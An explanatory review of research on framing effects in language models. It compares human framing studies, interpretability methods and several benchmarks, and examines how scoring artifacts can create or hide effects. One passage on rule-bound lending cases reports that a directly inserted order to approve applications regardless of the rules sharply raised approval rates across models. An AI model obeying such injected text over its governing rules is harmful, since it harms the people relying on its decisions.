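# Whether framing-dependent reasoning in language models is a fixed property of how they represent knowledge

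## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Framing is the way a problem is worded or presented, as distinct from its facts and the task. Psychologists have studied for decades how it affects human choices. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also tend to answer the same problem differently when its wording changes, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute this to how a model represents knowledge, which would make the tendency hard or impossible to remove. Others think the model learned it in training and could lose it with further training, or suspect that flawed measurement produces part of the effect.

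The best-known demonstration of framing effects in people uses an imaginary epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to suppose that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths instead. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university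 faculty and physicians.

A framing effect is a systematic change in answers, in a predictable direction, when only the framing changes. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark for language models, also requires that the underlying evidence and the fact it determines stay the same. Two prompts form a matched pair if they have the same facts and the same correct answer and differ only in framing. The disease problem does not quite fit this definition, because neither programme is the correct one. Both save 200 people on average, and the choice between them depends on one's attitude to risk. For this problem, the definition can require only that whichever programme is right under one framing is also right under the other.

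In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, a person first sets up the problem, which includes choosing a reference point from which outcomes count as gains or losses, and then evaluates the options. The evaluation uses a value function *v* that flattens out as gains or losses grow. With *v*(0) = 0, this curvature makes *v*(200) larger than a third of *v*(600), which favours the certain rescue. It also makes *v*(−400) worse than two thirds of *v*(−600), which favours the gamble. The theory also adjusts probabilities, but the curvature alone produces the pattern. If the evaluation were linear in both value and probability, the person would have the same preference under either wording, even after setting up the problem differently each time. So a person or a language model can represent a problem in two different ways and still make the same choice.

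### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. After training, the same weights process every prompt, and nothing a user types changes them. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights without finding it in the prompt. Naming the capital of France takes stored knowledge, whereas the disease problem includes every number needed for the choice.

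Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. A model has dozens of layers, which run in order. If *h* is the vector at some position before a layer and *u* is what the layer computes for that position, the vector afterwards is *h* + *u*. Part of *u* comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, so the vector at "die" can include information about the number 400 from earlier in the sentence. The rest comes from a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every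 possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, so they vary with the prompt, while the model's weights stay the same. In the usual design, attention at each position can't draw on later tokens. So if both prompts in a matched pair open with the same text, such as the cover story of the disease problem, the activations over that text are identical and begin to differ at the first token that differs. Apart from randomness in sampling tokens, any difference between the two answers must arise at or after that token.

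A probe, one of several tools for studying a model's internals, is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on many statements with known truth values, saves the residual-stream vector at the end of each, and fits a formula that separates the true statements from the false. If the formula also works on new statements, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

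Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the information. It replaces activations from one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. A researcher could run the model on the "saved" version of the disease problem, record the vector from one layer and position, and insert it at the corresponding place while the model processes the "die" version. If the model switches from the gamble to the certain option, the choice depends on something in that vector. If the choice stays the same, the cause may lie elsewhere, or the model may carry the same information in several places.

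Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. Researchers often compute the vector by averaging the activations over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over a contrasting set, then add some multiple of it during a new run. If the output changes as intended, adding the vector is enough to cause that change. However, a large multiple can also produce behaviour that no ordinary prompt would, so steering alone is weak evidence about how the model normally reaches its answers.

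### Three meanings of "fixed"

The claim that framing-dependent reasoning is a fixed property of how language models represent knowledge combines several ideas, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The mildest version of the claim, the conditioning reading, is that any system that conditions on text has internal states that vary with the wording. This is true of every language model, since different tokens start from different vectors. But different internal states don't by themselves lead to different answers. A pocket calculator holds different digits in memory for 2 + 6 and 4 + 4 and still displays 8 for both. A model that answered every matched pair consistently would also have wording-dependent activations, so a probe that can distinguish "saved" prompts from "die" prompts shows only that the activations differ, which the network's design already guarantees.

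It is also easy to find models whose behaviour varies with the prompt while their weights stay fixed. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or left it open. They presented the same pairs under four instructions, one neutral and the others oriented towards support, contradiction or uncertainty. Across the four, Qwen3-4B gave more than one label to 24 per cent of the pairs, Mistral-7B to 35 per cent and SmolLM2-1.7B to 57 per cent. Much of this variation was in a consistent direction. Mistral-7B identified 19 per cent of the real contradictions under the neutral instruction, 45 per cent under the contradiction-oriented one and 1 per cent under the uncertainty-oriented one.

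These shifts are large, but they are weak evidence for anything stronger than the conditioning reading. An instruction that stresses contradiction arguably sets a slightly different task, so the prompts are not strict matched pairs. Kim and colleagues also used a small set of hand-written prompts and left testing paraphrases to future work, so it is unclear how much of the shift would have occurred with any rewording.

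The storage reading makes the stronger claim that a model stores facts in a way that lets only some wordings retrieve them. Such a model could state a fact in reply to one question and fail on another with the same meaning, because the second question never triggers retrieval of the fact. The disease problem cannot test this, since its prompt contains all the facts. A suitable test needs a fact the model has stored and two differently worded questions that ask for it. The storage reading would gain support if the failure persisted over repeated runs and many rewordings of the unsuccessful question, a probe found no trace of the fact in the activations, and patching in the activation vector from the successful run restored the answer. A probe that found the right answer inside the model while the output was wrong would be evidence against the reading, because it would mean the model retrieved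 the fact and lost it later. It would also count against the reading if brief training on the form of the question made the facts available without ever mentioning them. A failed probe by itself proves little, because the activations can contain information in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

On the tendency reading, the model can access the facts but has learned to let irrelevant wording change its answers. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that human language carries human habits of judgement, and that models may have acquired the bias when they learned the language. In one condition, the study presents the choice in purely mathematical form, without natural language. If the bias comes from language, it should be weaker in that condition.

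Research on people gives some reason to distinguish access to information from its use. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger, who tracked which pieces of information people opened while they worked on the disease problem. The search did not differ between the gain and loss versions, even where the choices did. This finding about how people look up information does not transfer directly to a transformer, but it shows that a framing effect can arise even when people have the same facts.

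Testing the tendency reading requires comparing the flip rate with a noise floor. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs on which the model's decision changes. The noise floor is the flip rate when the same wording is run twice, or reworded without changing the frame. A model's decision can change even on identical prompts because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. If 12 pairs in 100 flip between frames and 10 in 100 flip between identical runs, there is almost no framing effect to explain. The results support the tendency reading if the flip rate clearly exceeds the noise floor, the flips tend to go in one direction, and the change in wording adds no relevant information. A flip rate at the noise floor across many kinds of framing counts against it.

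Tversky and Kahneman could not compute a flip rate, because each respondent saw only one version. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that gave people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem in turn. In the gain version 71 per cent chose the certain option, compared with 55 per cent in the loss version. This gap was far smaller than in 1981, and about a fifth of the participants showed the effect in their own two answers. People who have just answered one version may well try to be consistent on the next. A tester can give a language model each version separately, with no trace of the other. The disease problem is still a poor test, because it may appear in the training data, and the model could then be giving consistent answers from memory.

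Even a well-established tendency need not be permanent. If training lowered the flip rate on kinds of framing absent from the training examples, and the model still responded to relevant context, the tendency would be learned and removable. If the effect returned with every new kind of framing, "fixed" would be a more accurate description. There is evidence on both sides. Models built from the same pretrained model have been found to share similar biases. But consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it does to the same prompt without it, has reduced some biases.

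### When wording carries information

All of this assumes that the tester can tell which differences in wording are irrelevant. Some psychologists have argued for two decades that this is harder than it looks. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, pointed out that two descriptions can be logically equivalent, each entailing the other, without being equivalent in information. They are equivalent in information only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears the phrase and infers that the cup was recently full is usually right.

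Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences can cause a framing effect. They asked 414 undergraduates to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team. Those who read that a player "made 40% of his shots" rated his value at 4.93 out of 10 on average, and those who read that he "missed 60%" rated it at 3.42. Other participants read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" estimated that a typical player makes the equivalent of 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" estimated 49%. The experimenters gave these estimates as background to further participants, who all read the player's record in both forms at once. Those given an estimate from a "made" reader rated him at 5.50, and those given one from a "missed" reader rated him at 4.46, so the effect reappeared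 among people who had never seen a one-sided description.

The weakest evidence is the difference between the two sets of estimates, which was barely statistically significant and was no longer significant when the analysis included eight excluded participants. If framing works through guesses about what is typical, it should matter less to people who already know. A second experiment tested this with 364 people recruited online. For participants who got every question wrong on a basketball quiz, a statistical model fitted to the data predicted a gap of 2.27 points between the two descriptions of a professional player's free throws. For those who got every question right, it predicted a gap of 0.56. Basketball knowledge made almost no difference on an unrelated medical question (2.46 against 2.38). An unplanned analysis complicates the result, since the pattern held for women, but men showed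 no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

People also discount a frame when they have reason to distrust its source. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants in total. The framing effect shrank consistently when the speaker and listener were competitors, but only sometimes when the speaker's freedom to choose the frame was restricted.

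The objection applies to language models because their training text comes from speakers with these same habits. A model could learn from this text that people tend to mention survival rates when survival is better than usual. If it then rates a treatment more highly after reading "85% survive" than after reading "15% die", it may be making an inference that is sound in ordinary conversation. A high flip rate on such pairs would therefore not show that its reasoning is faulty.

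It is less clear how far the objection extends. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that information leakage explains the framing effect in the disease problem. Each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or lives lost, so for leakage to explain the effect, those terms would somehow have to favour one programme.

Other critics doubt that the two versions are equivalent. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that "200 people are saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, while the gamble spells out both outcomes. Adding the missing half changes the framing effect radically, and it eliminated the effect in an experiment by Kühberger that McKenzie and colleagues describe. David Mandel has proposed that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. On that reading, the certain option saves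 at least as many people as the gamble does on average, and possibly more. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, the certain option is at least as bad as the gamble and possibly worse, so a sensible person would choose as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. McKenzie and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation, because framing effects also occur with sums of money, where hardly anyone would read a sure gain as a minimum.

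They also argue that someone whose values do not settle which programme is better makes no mistake by choosing one under the first wording and the other under the second. That may excuse an individual, but it is less reassuring about a model that advises thousands of people, because two people could receive opposite advice on the same facts if they phrased the question differently.

Dependence on context can be considered useful when the wording changes what a careful reader should conclude about the facts, the speaker or the task. For example, a request to explain something to a child should change the answer. The dependence is unwarranted when the answer changes but those conclusions should not. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes *equivalence framing*, which redescribes identical facts, from *emphasis framing*, which selects different true facts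 and need not convey the same information. Only equivalence framing yields matched pairs, and the information objection can apply even to those.

Test design can limit how much a model can reasonably infer from the choice of frame. The tester can state the typical value in both prompts, as Leong and colleagues did for their final group, so that the frame conveys less extra information. A better option is to include a rule that determines the answer. For example, a lender might approve applicants whose group has a default rate below 5 in 100. Whether the prompt reports that 96 in 100 repay or that 4 in 100 default, the correct decision is to approve, and no inference about the speaker's attitude would justify a refusal. The test also needs prompts in which the figure itself changes, say to 7 defaults in 100, so that the correct decision is to refuse. Otherwise, a model that approved every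 application would get a perfect score, a flip rate of zero.

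## Decisions that change with the telling of the same facts

A lending threshold determines the answer, but many decisions that people might put to a language model have no such rule. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FRAGILE, a benchmark made up mostly of these decisions. Its 24,070 scenarios cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between a person's obligations to work, family and friends. In each, the model picks one of two options.

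FRAGILE changes the telling in three ways. *Value-tinted narration* rewrites the scenario to emphasize one of ten basic human values, such as security or tradition. *Temporal slice* rewrites the options so that one option's consequences seem imminent and the other's seem distant. *Narrative vividness* turns the plain description of an option into an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". Language models wrote the new versions, and another model graded them on whether they kept the facts the same.

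One published pair, which received full marks, concerns the sacrifice of a child to avert a disaster. In the original, the disaster "might" extinguish civilisation, and the narrator is certain that the sacrifice would stop it. The security version calls the disaster "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice "the one action that will prevent it". It also omits the child's family, whom the original counts among those harmed. Because the rewrite makes the disaster more certain and rules out any alternative, a careful person could reasonably answer the two versions differently. The published example of temporal framing has a similar problem, since the original option funds a community's "immediate needs" and the rewrite funds its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different policy. The typical pair may be sound, as the grader gave value-tinted rewrites an average of 4.44 out of 5 for keeping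 the facts and three human raters gave a sample 4.51, but these examples show how much a rewrite could change and still get full marks.

Hwang and colleagues ran the main test on three small open models. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, took the majority answer, and counted a flip when it changed. They also measured a noise floor using paraphrases that kept the original frame. The table gives both flip rates as percentages.

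| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B: framed / paraphrased | Mistral 7B: framed / paraphrased | Qwen2.5 7B: framed / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9 / 18.0 | 36.3 / 21.4 | 47.2 / 21.5 |
| Temporal slice | 30.2 / 23.3 | 23.0 / 15.9 | 37.9 / 19.8 |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4 / 18.5 | 8.6 / 11.3 | 14.0 / 14.0 |

The paper's headline average of 28.6 per cent matches the overall figure for Llama alone, but the mean over the three models is 27.6. Much of either figure is noise. Llama's three paraphrase rates average about 20 per cent, so framing accounts for perhaps 9 points of its 28.6. The effect of value-tinted narration is clearly above the noise floor in all three models, but the effect of vividness is not above it in any.

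Flip rates alone may understate the difference between value-tinted narration and paraphrase, because a paraphrase often changes a decision that was already close to even. Hwang and colleagues therefore also counted flips in which the distribution of answers moved by at least 0.3. These made up 30.5 per cent of Llama's cases under value-tinted narration, against 3.9 per cent for paraphrases. That supports a real effect, although the reporting is inconsistent. They define the distance between distributions in two ways that differ by a factor of two, and elsewhere they give the 30.5 per cent figure as 20.9 per cent.

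The direction of the flips is weak evidence that framing caused them. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option each model chose in the original scenario, then framed the new version to favour the other one. With only two options, every flip is towards the option the frame favours, including flips that noise alone would have caused. A set of frames favouring the model's original choice would have helped to separate the effect of framing from noise.

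Temporal framing had by far its largest effect in medical triage, where Llama flipped in 78.8 per cent of cases, compared with 42.2 per cent for paraphrases. In moral dilemmas, both Llama and Mistral flipped less often under temporal framing than under paraphrase. Urgency ought to matter most in triage. If one option describes what will happen "right now" and the other what will happen "in the long run", a model that chooses the first may be using the wording as evidence about which patient can wait.

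### Does the cause lie deeper than the prompt?

Hwang and colleagues argue that framing acts through internal pathways that changing the prompt cannot affect. Part of their evidence comes from the *logit lens*, a method for reading a model's provisional answer partway through its computation. The method multiplies the residual-stream vector *h* from an earlier layer by *W*, the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer. The product *Wh* contains a score, or logit, for every token, including the labels of the two options.

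Let *m* be the score of the model's original choice minus the score of the alternative, measured at the position where the model is about to answer. The effect of the frame at a given layer is *m*(framed) − *m*(original), so a negative value means the frame has reduced the original choice's lead. Hwang and colleagues compared this effect between cases where the model's choice flipped and cases where it did not. The two groups barely differed in the early and middle layers but differed sharply in the last few, though under value-tinted narration small differences appeared from the middle layers onwards.

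The researchers take the pattern to suggest that framing leaves the model's intermediate representations of meaning unchanged and acts in the final stages. The logit lens provides only weak support for that conclusion. It detects only information that already points towards an answer token, so it could miss a framing effect that a middle layer holds in another form. The researchers also sorted the cases by whether the final answer changed, which nearly guarantees some gap at the end.

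The words the lens shows are suggestive at best. Under temporal framing, Mistral's activations pointed towards "immediate" and "instantly", but the framed options already contained similar words. Under vivid wording, the lens showed "tie" in Llama. Hwang and colleagues read this as ambivalence, which may be right, but the prompt also listed "tie" as a permitted answer.

The argument also rests on the failure of simple remedies. When the prompt told the models to evaluate the case objectively, overall flip rates rose to 50.7 per cent for Llama, 52.3 for Mistral and 53.1 for Qwen. Asking for a short rationale before the decision, or for a third-person perspective, also made matters worse, as did steering in most settings.

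These failures are hard to interpret. Two answers picked at random from two options differ half the time, so flip rates near 50 per cent could mean that the remedies made the models answer at random. Even vivid wording, which changed the untreated models' answers no more than paraphrasing did, produced flip rates between 46 and 54 per cent under the objectivity instruction. The paper notes that such prompts often shift the unframed answers too. It reports no paraphrase baseline for the remedies, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from framing.

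Their own method, Valign, combines a prompt with two changes to the activations. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text, tells the model to step back from the presentation and let its core values guide it. To prepare the first change, the researchers ask the model what values it uses in making decisions and extract a direction *w* from its activations. While the model reads a new case, Valign adds *αw* to *h*, the activation vector at the last token about two thirds of the way through the layers, where *α* sets the strength of the steering. It then subtracts from *h* + *αw* its projection onto the four directions in which activations differ most between versions with and without temporal or vivid framing.

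With Valign, the overall flip rate fell from 28.6 to 13.2 per cent in Llama, from 21.9 to 18.2 in Mistral and from 32.3 to 21.1 in Qwen. But a system prompt about values, with no change to the activations, lowered the rates to 20.8, 21.0 and 22.0 per cent respectively. That is nearly all of Valign's reduction for Qwen and about half of it for Llama. The same kind of instruction had little or no effect on Llama and Mistral when placed before or after the scenario in the user's text, so its position seems to matter.

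Under temporal framing, untreated Llama flipped its decision in 30.2 per cent of cases. A system prompt alone reduced this to 21.2 per cent, and Valign without the value direction, which is the prompt plus the projection, reduced it to 12.5 per cent. Removing the frame-sensitive directions therefore seems to help beyond the prompt's effect. It also suggests that information about the frame is already present two thirds of the way through the network, which fits poorly with the idea that framing acts only at the end. But when Hwang and colleagues kept the projection and the value direction and dropped the prompt, the flip rate rose to 39.0 per cent, worse than with no treatment.

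Their inference that the remedy must work on internal representations is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Every effect of a prompt passes through the activations, so editing them can change the outcome wherever the effect began. The experiments support only the narrower claim that certain directions in the activations influence the choice, and that a well-placed instruction can counteract some of that influence. None of these remedies changes the weights, so their failures are weak evidence about whether further training would work.

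A more consistent model does not necessarily make better decisions. On role conflicts with a designated right answer, Valign lowered Mistral's accuracy under value-tinted narration by 18.8 points to 42.1 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Llama's accuracy fell under all three framings, by up to 14.3 points, while Qwen's rose. Before treatment, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, flipped its decision in about 86 per cent of cases under every type of framing, including vividness. That rate is so high and so uniform that it looks more like a fault in the procedure than a framing effect.

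### When the question names an answer

A test is easier to interpret if the right answer is known in advance. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, had domain experts settle the answer for each of 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics, then varied the question without changing the case. They tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks whom to file against. The right category is "courts" and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". Kim and colleagues could put the bias in the question, by asking whether this is a consumer matter, in a premise that stressed the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop, or in both.

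Most of the effect on accuracy came from the wording of the question. With four options and a neutral question, the models scored between 55 and 62 per cent. When the question named a wrong option, accuracy ranged from 27.5 per cent for Mistral 7B to 61.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a misleading premise to such a question changed accuracy little, and eight of the nine models scored slightly higher with both than with the question alone.

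Adding a misleading premise to a neutral question did not appear to reduce accuracy, which was between 67 and 85 per cent. The models scored lower with no premise, which is odd if the premise really steered them towards a wrong answer. The premise may have helped by pointing to relevant parts of the case. The items may also be flawed, since the published yes/no example pairs the misleading premise with a question that names the right category. The evidence that premises matter little is therefore weaker than the evidence that naming an answer matters a great deal.

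The effect was also smaller in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4 per cent when the question named the right option and 34.3 per cent when it named a wrong one, a gap of 50 points. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap was 6 points. It narrowed with size in all four model families, although some of the larger models are also newer. Such large differences between models with the same basic design are some evidence against the view that this dependence is a fixed property of language models.

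Kim and colleagues put more weight on a stricter score, under which a model passes a case only if it answers every version correctly. On yes/no questions, every model scored zero. But each case had about 63 such questions on average, so a model with a 98 per cent chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the others, would pass only about 28 per cent of cases. Half of the questions were negated, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", so they tested how models handle negation as well as framing. Average accuracy on individual yes/no questions was only 52 to 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

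They attribute the collapse to inconsistency rather than a lack of knowledge. Both probably contributed, because the models got around two in five questions wrong even when the wording was neutral. A model that is unsure of the category has little reason to reject the answer the question suggests. The models also had to answer immediately, without working through the case.

### One vote, two descriptions

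Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report one of the largest reversals, from a single pair of prompts. They gave 82 models an imaginary vote between options A and B. In the first prompt, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, in separate sessions.

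Across all models, B was chosen in 4.3 per cent of responses to the first prompt and 68.8 per cent of responses to the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25 to 35 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. With 1,640 responses to each prompt, random sampling cannot explain the overall change. But the experiment did not include paraphrases of either prompt, so it cannot separate the effect of the intended frame from the effects of other details in the two texts.

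Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent and support this with a table of who survives in each case, but the table includes outcomes that the prompts do not state. Only the first prompt states that choosing A guarantees survival. The second does not specify what happens to people who choose A if A wins, though most readers would assume that they live. Only the second states that everyone survives if B wins, which readers of the first have to infer. The two also differ at an exact tie, which the second does not cover.

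Even if both prompts spelled out every outcome, the wording could still matter for good reason. Whether B is dangerous depends on what other people choose, and a voter would naturally assume that those people are reading the same prompt. A prompt that presents B as the way for everyone to survive gives each reader reason to expect more votes for B, which makes B safer. A prompt that opens with the guaranteed safety of A has the opposite effect. Because the wording is evidence of how others are likely to vote, a model that responds to it is not necessarily making an error.

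In an exploratory comparison, B's share rose less between the two prompts when models showed their reasoning (from 0.3 to 25.4 per cent) than when they did not (from 5.4 to 81.1 per cent). Wang and Zhang did not compare otherwise identical models, so the smaller increase may reflect other differences between the models that showed their reasoning and those that did not.

### When a rule settles the decision

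In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) found almost the opposite with eight models and nine cases in lending, medical triage and academic appeals. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of hardship and danger, and another adds a neutral passage of similar length on an unrelated subject. A third raises the score to 700, which should change the decision to approval.

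The emotional account changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points relative to the neutral passage, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Decisions differed in 2.9 per cent of 6,734 matched pairs, and the changes went almost equally in both directions. The models responded correctly to changed evidence 82.2 per cent of the time, so they were not simply repeating one answer. Most of the failures came from two academic cases that depended on what counts as adequate documentation.

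The main prompts told the models to ignore the personal story, so the result might show only that models follow instructions. When Chun and Elkins removed those instructions, the shift was +1.0 point. When they also removed the rules that declared such stories inadmissible and placed the story among the case facts, the shift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They treat this as practically negligible, but the upper end is well beyond the 3-point margin they had set, so a modest effect remains possible in that condition.

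Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, gave a similar but much less precise result. For OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 together, the shift was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.3 to +6.5, based on 581 valid responses out of 720 attempts. DeepSeek R1's visible reasoning mentioned the emotional story every time and described it as irrelevant before applying the rules. This is consistent with the model reading the story and setting it aside, although the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the decision.

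One result may reflect an error in scoring. In a small follow-up with stories designed to be more persuasive, the flip rate was 43.2 per cent, but the net shift was only +0.6 points. The scoring may have paired responses from different cases, although it is also possible that many decisions changed and the changes cancelled out. In a separate experiment with the same nine cases, about a third of the models' ordinary decisions were approvals, and pairing such decisions at random would give a flip rate of about 45 per cent.

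Better models alone don't explain the difference from FRAGILE, since both studies include small ones. Mistral 7B flipped in 36.3 per cent of FRAGILE's value-tinted cases. In the rule-bound cases, the emotional story lowered a Mistral 7B model's approval rate by 2.6 points, and missing responses make even that figure doubtful. Other irrelevant text can still sway such models. When Chun and Elkins inserted a direct order to approve regardless of the rules, approvals across the eight models rose from 33.8 to 84.8 per cent.

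A more likely explanation is that wording can affect some tasks more than others. A credit score of 672 is below 680 however sad the accompanying story is, but a moral dilemma has no such threshold, so a small change of emphasis can change a close decision. Chun and Elkins saw a hint of this when they tried three cases with less certain answers. In an academic case that turned on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, but the interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so this could be chance.

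The two studies also changed different things. FRAGILE rewrites the scenario or the options, so the model has no unaltered version to rely on. Chun and Elkins added a story but kept the decisive fact, a credit score of 672, the same in the emotional and neutral versions. Their experiment therefore tests resistance to irrelevant additions more than resistance to framing in the strict sense. Rewording the decisive fact, for instance by describing the score as 8 points short of the minimum in one version and as nearly 99 per cent of it in another, would show whether an explicit rule also protects against framing in that sense.

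## How the method of testing can create or hide an effect

A flip rate measures how often a model's recorded answer changes with the wording, but the recorded answer can differ from the one the model gave. If a model gives the same answer to two wordings in slightly different forms, a rigid scoring rule may accept only one of them and count a false flip. A flip rate can also miss a real effect when the wording brings the model much closer to changing its choice but the recorded choice stays the same.

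### Correct answers that score as wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of language models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models on six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three with open-ended answers. For each benchmark they used 12 templates. A template is the text around a question, including the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. The question and the content of the options stay the same across templates. For example, one template labels the options A to D and asks for the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbers them 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:".

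Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by *log-likelihood*. The software looks up the probability the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and records the most probable option as the answer, without letting the model write a reply. This works well if the model was about to write only a letter. But suppose the right answer is C and the template asks for a full sentence. The model might put 99 per cent of its probability on "I", the first word of "I have chosen option C". That might leave perhaps 0.02 per cent for "A", which is also a common way to begin an English sentence, and 0.01 per cent for "C". The software then records A and marks the model wrong, although the model would have chosen C in its written reply.

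Rigid answer matching lets the model write a reply but compares its words with a reference answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", both shares are one half, so a correct answer scores 0.5. If a different template happened to lead the model to write the numeral, the same knowledge would score 1.

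Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge, a second language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the average accuracy was 90 per cent and the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the scores under the worst template probably did not reflect the model's answers at all.

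The models' rankings also became more consistent, though on some benchmarks they still depended considerably on the template. Hua and colleagues ranked the four open models under each template and calculated how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical order. On ARC-Challenge, the average agreement rose from 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

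*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, warns that judges' verdicts can depend on the prompt, the scoring instructions and the length of the answer. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides a benchmark for measuring judges' sensitivity to prompts. In this study, the judge only had to compare a reply with a known answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of three human raters overall, though less well on NarrativeQA. A judge is not always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, rule-based scoring that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

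The improvement does not seem to depend on recent training. For Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points when Hua and colleagues switched to the judge. Much of the swing in benchmark scores disappears when only the scoring changes, which is evidence against treating wide swings as a sign of how models represent knowledge.

However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. If 10 questions in 100 go from right to wrong under a new template and 10 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. The human raters checked 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark, and gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 73 per cent of them. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 52 per cent. The models always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these changes. The changes may still be rare for any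 single template. If each template had an independent 2.6 per cent chance of producing an unusual verdict, about 27 per cent of questions would show at least one among 12.

The criticism therefore applies to studies that change the format of a prompt or paraphrase its instructions and then report a change in accuracy. It is much weaker when the decision itself changes. If a model approves a loan under one wording and clearly refuses it under another, a more careful reading of the two replies will find the same disagreement. Scoring errors are also unlikely to explain the effect of value-tinted narration in FRAGILE, where flips were far more common with it than with paraphrases of the same scenarios.

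### Rewording the question itself

Hua and colleagues mostly varied the text around the question. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded the question itself and left the answer options unchanged. The test used about 300 questions each from ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, and two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased.

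Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in all four comparisons when the questions were paraphrased. On ARC-Easy, Mistral fell from 84 to 74 per cent, the largest drop, and Qwen fell from 90 to 84 per cent. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have seen the original questions in training and partly relied on their familiar wording. If so, the original scores overstate what the models can do, and the paraphrased scores are more accurate.

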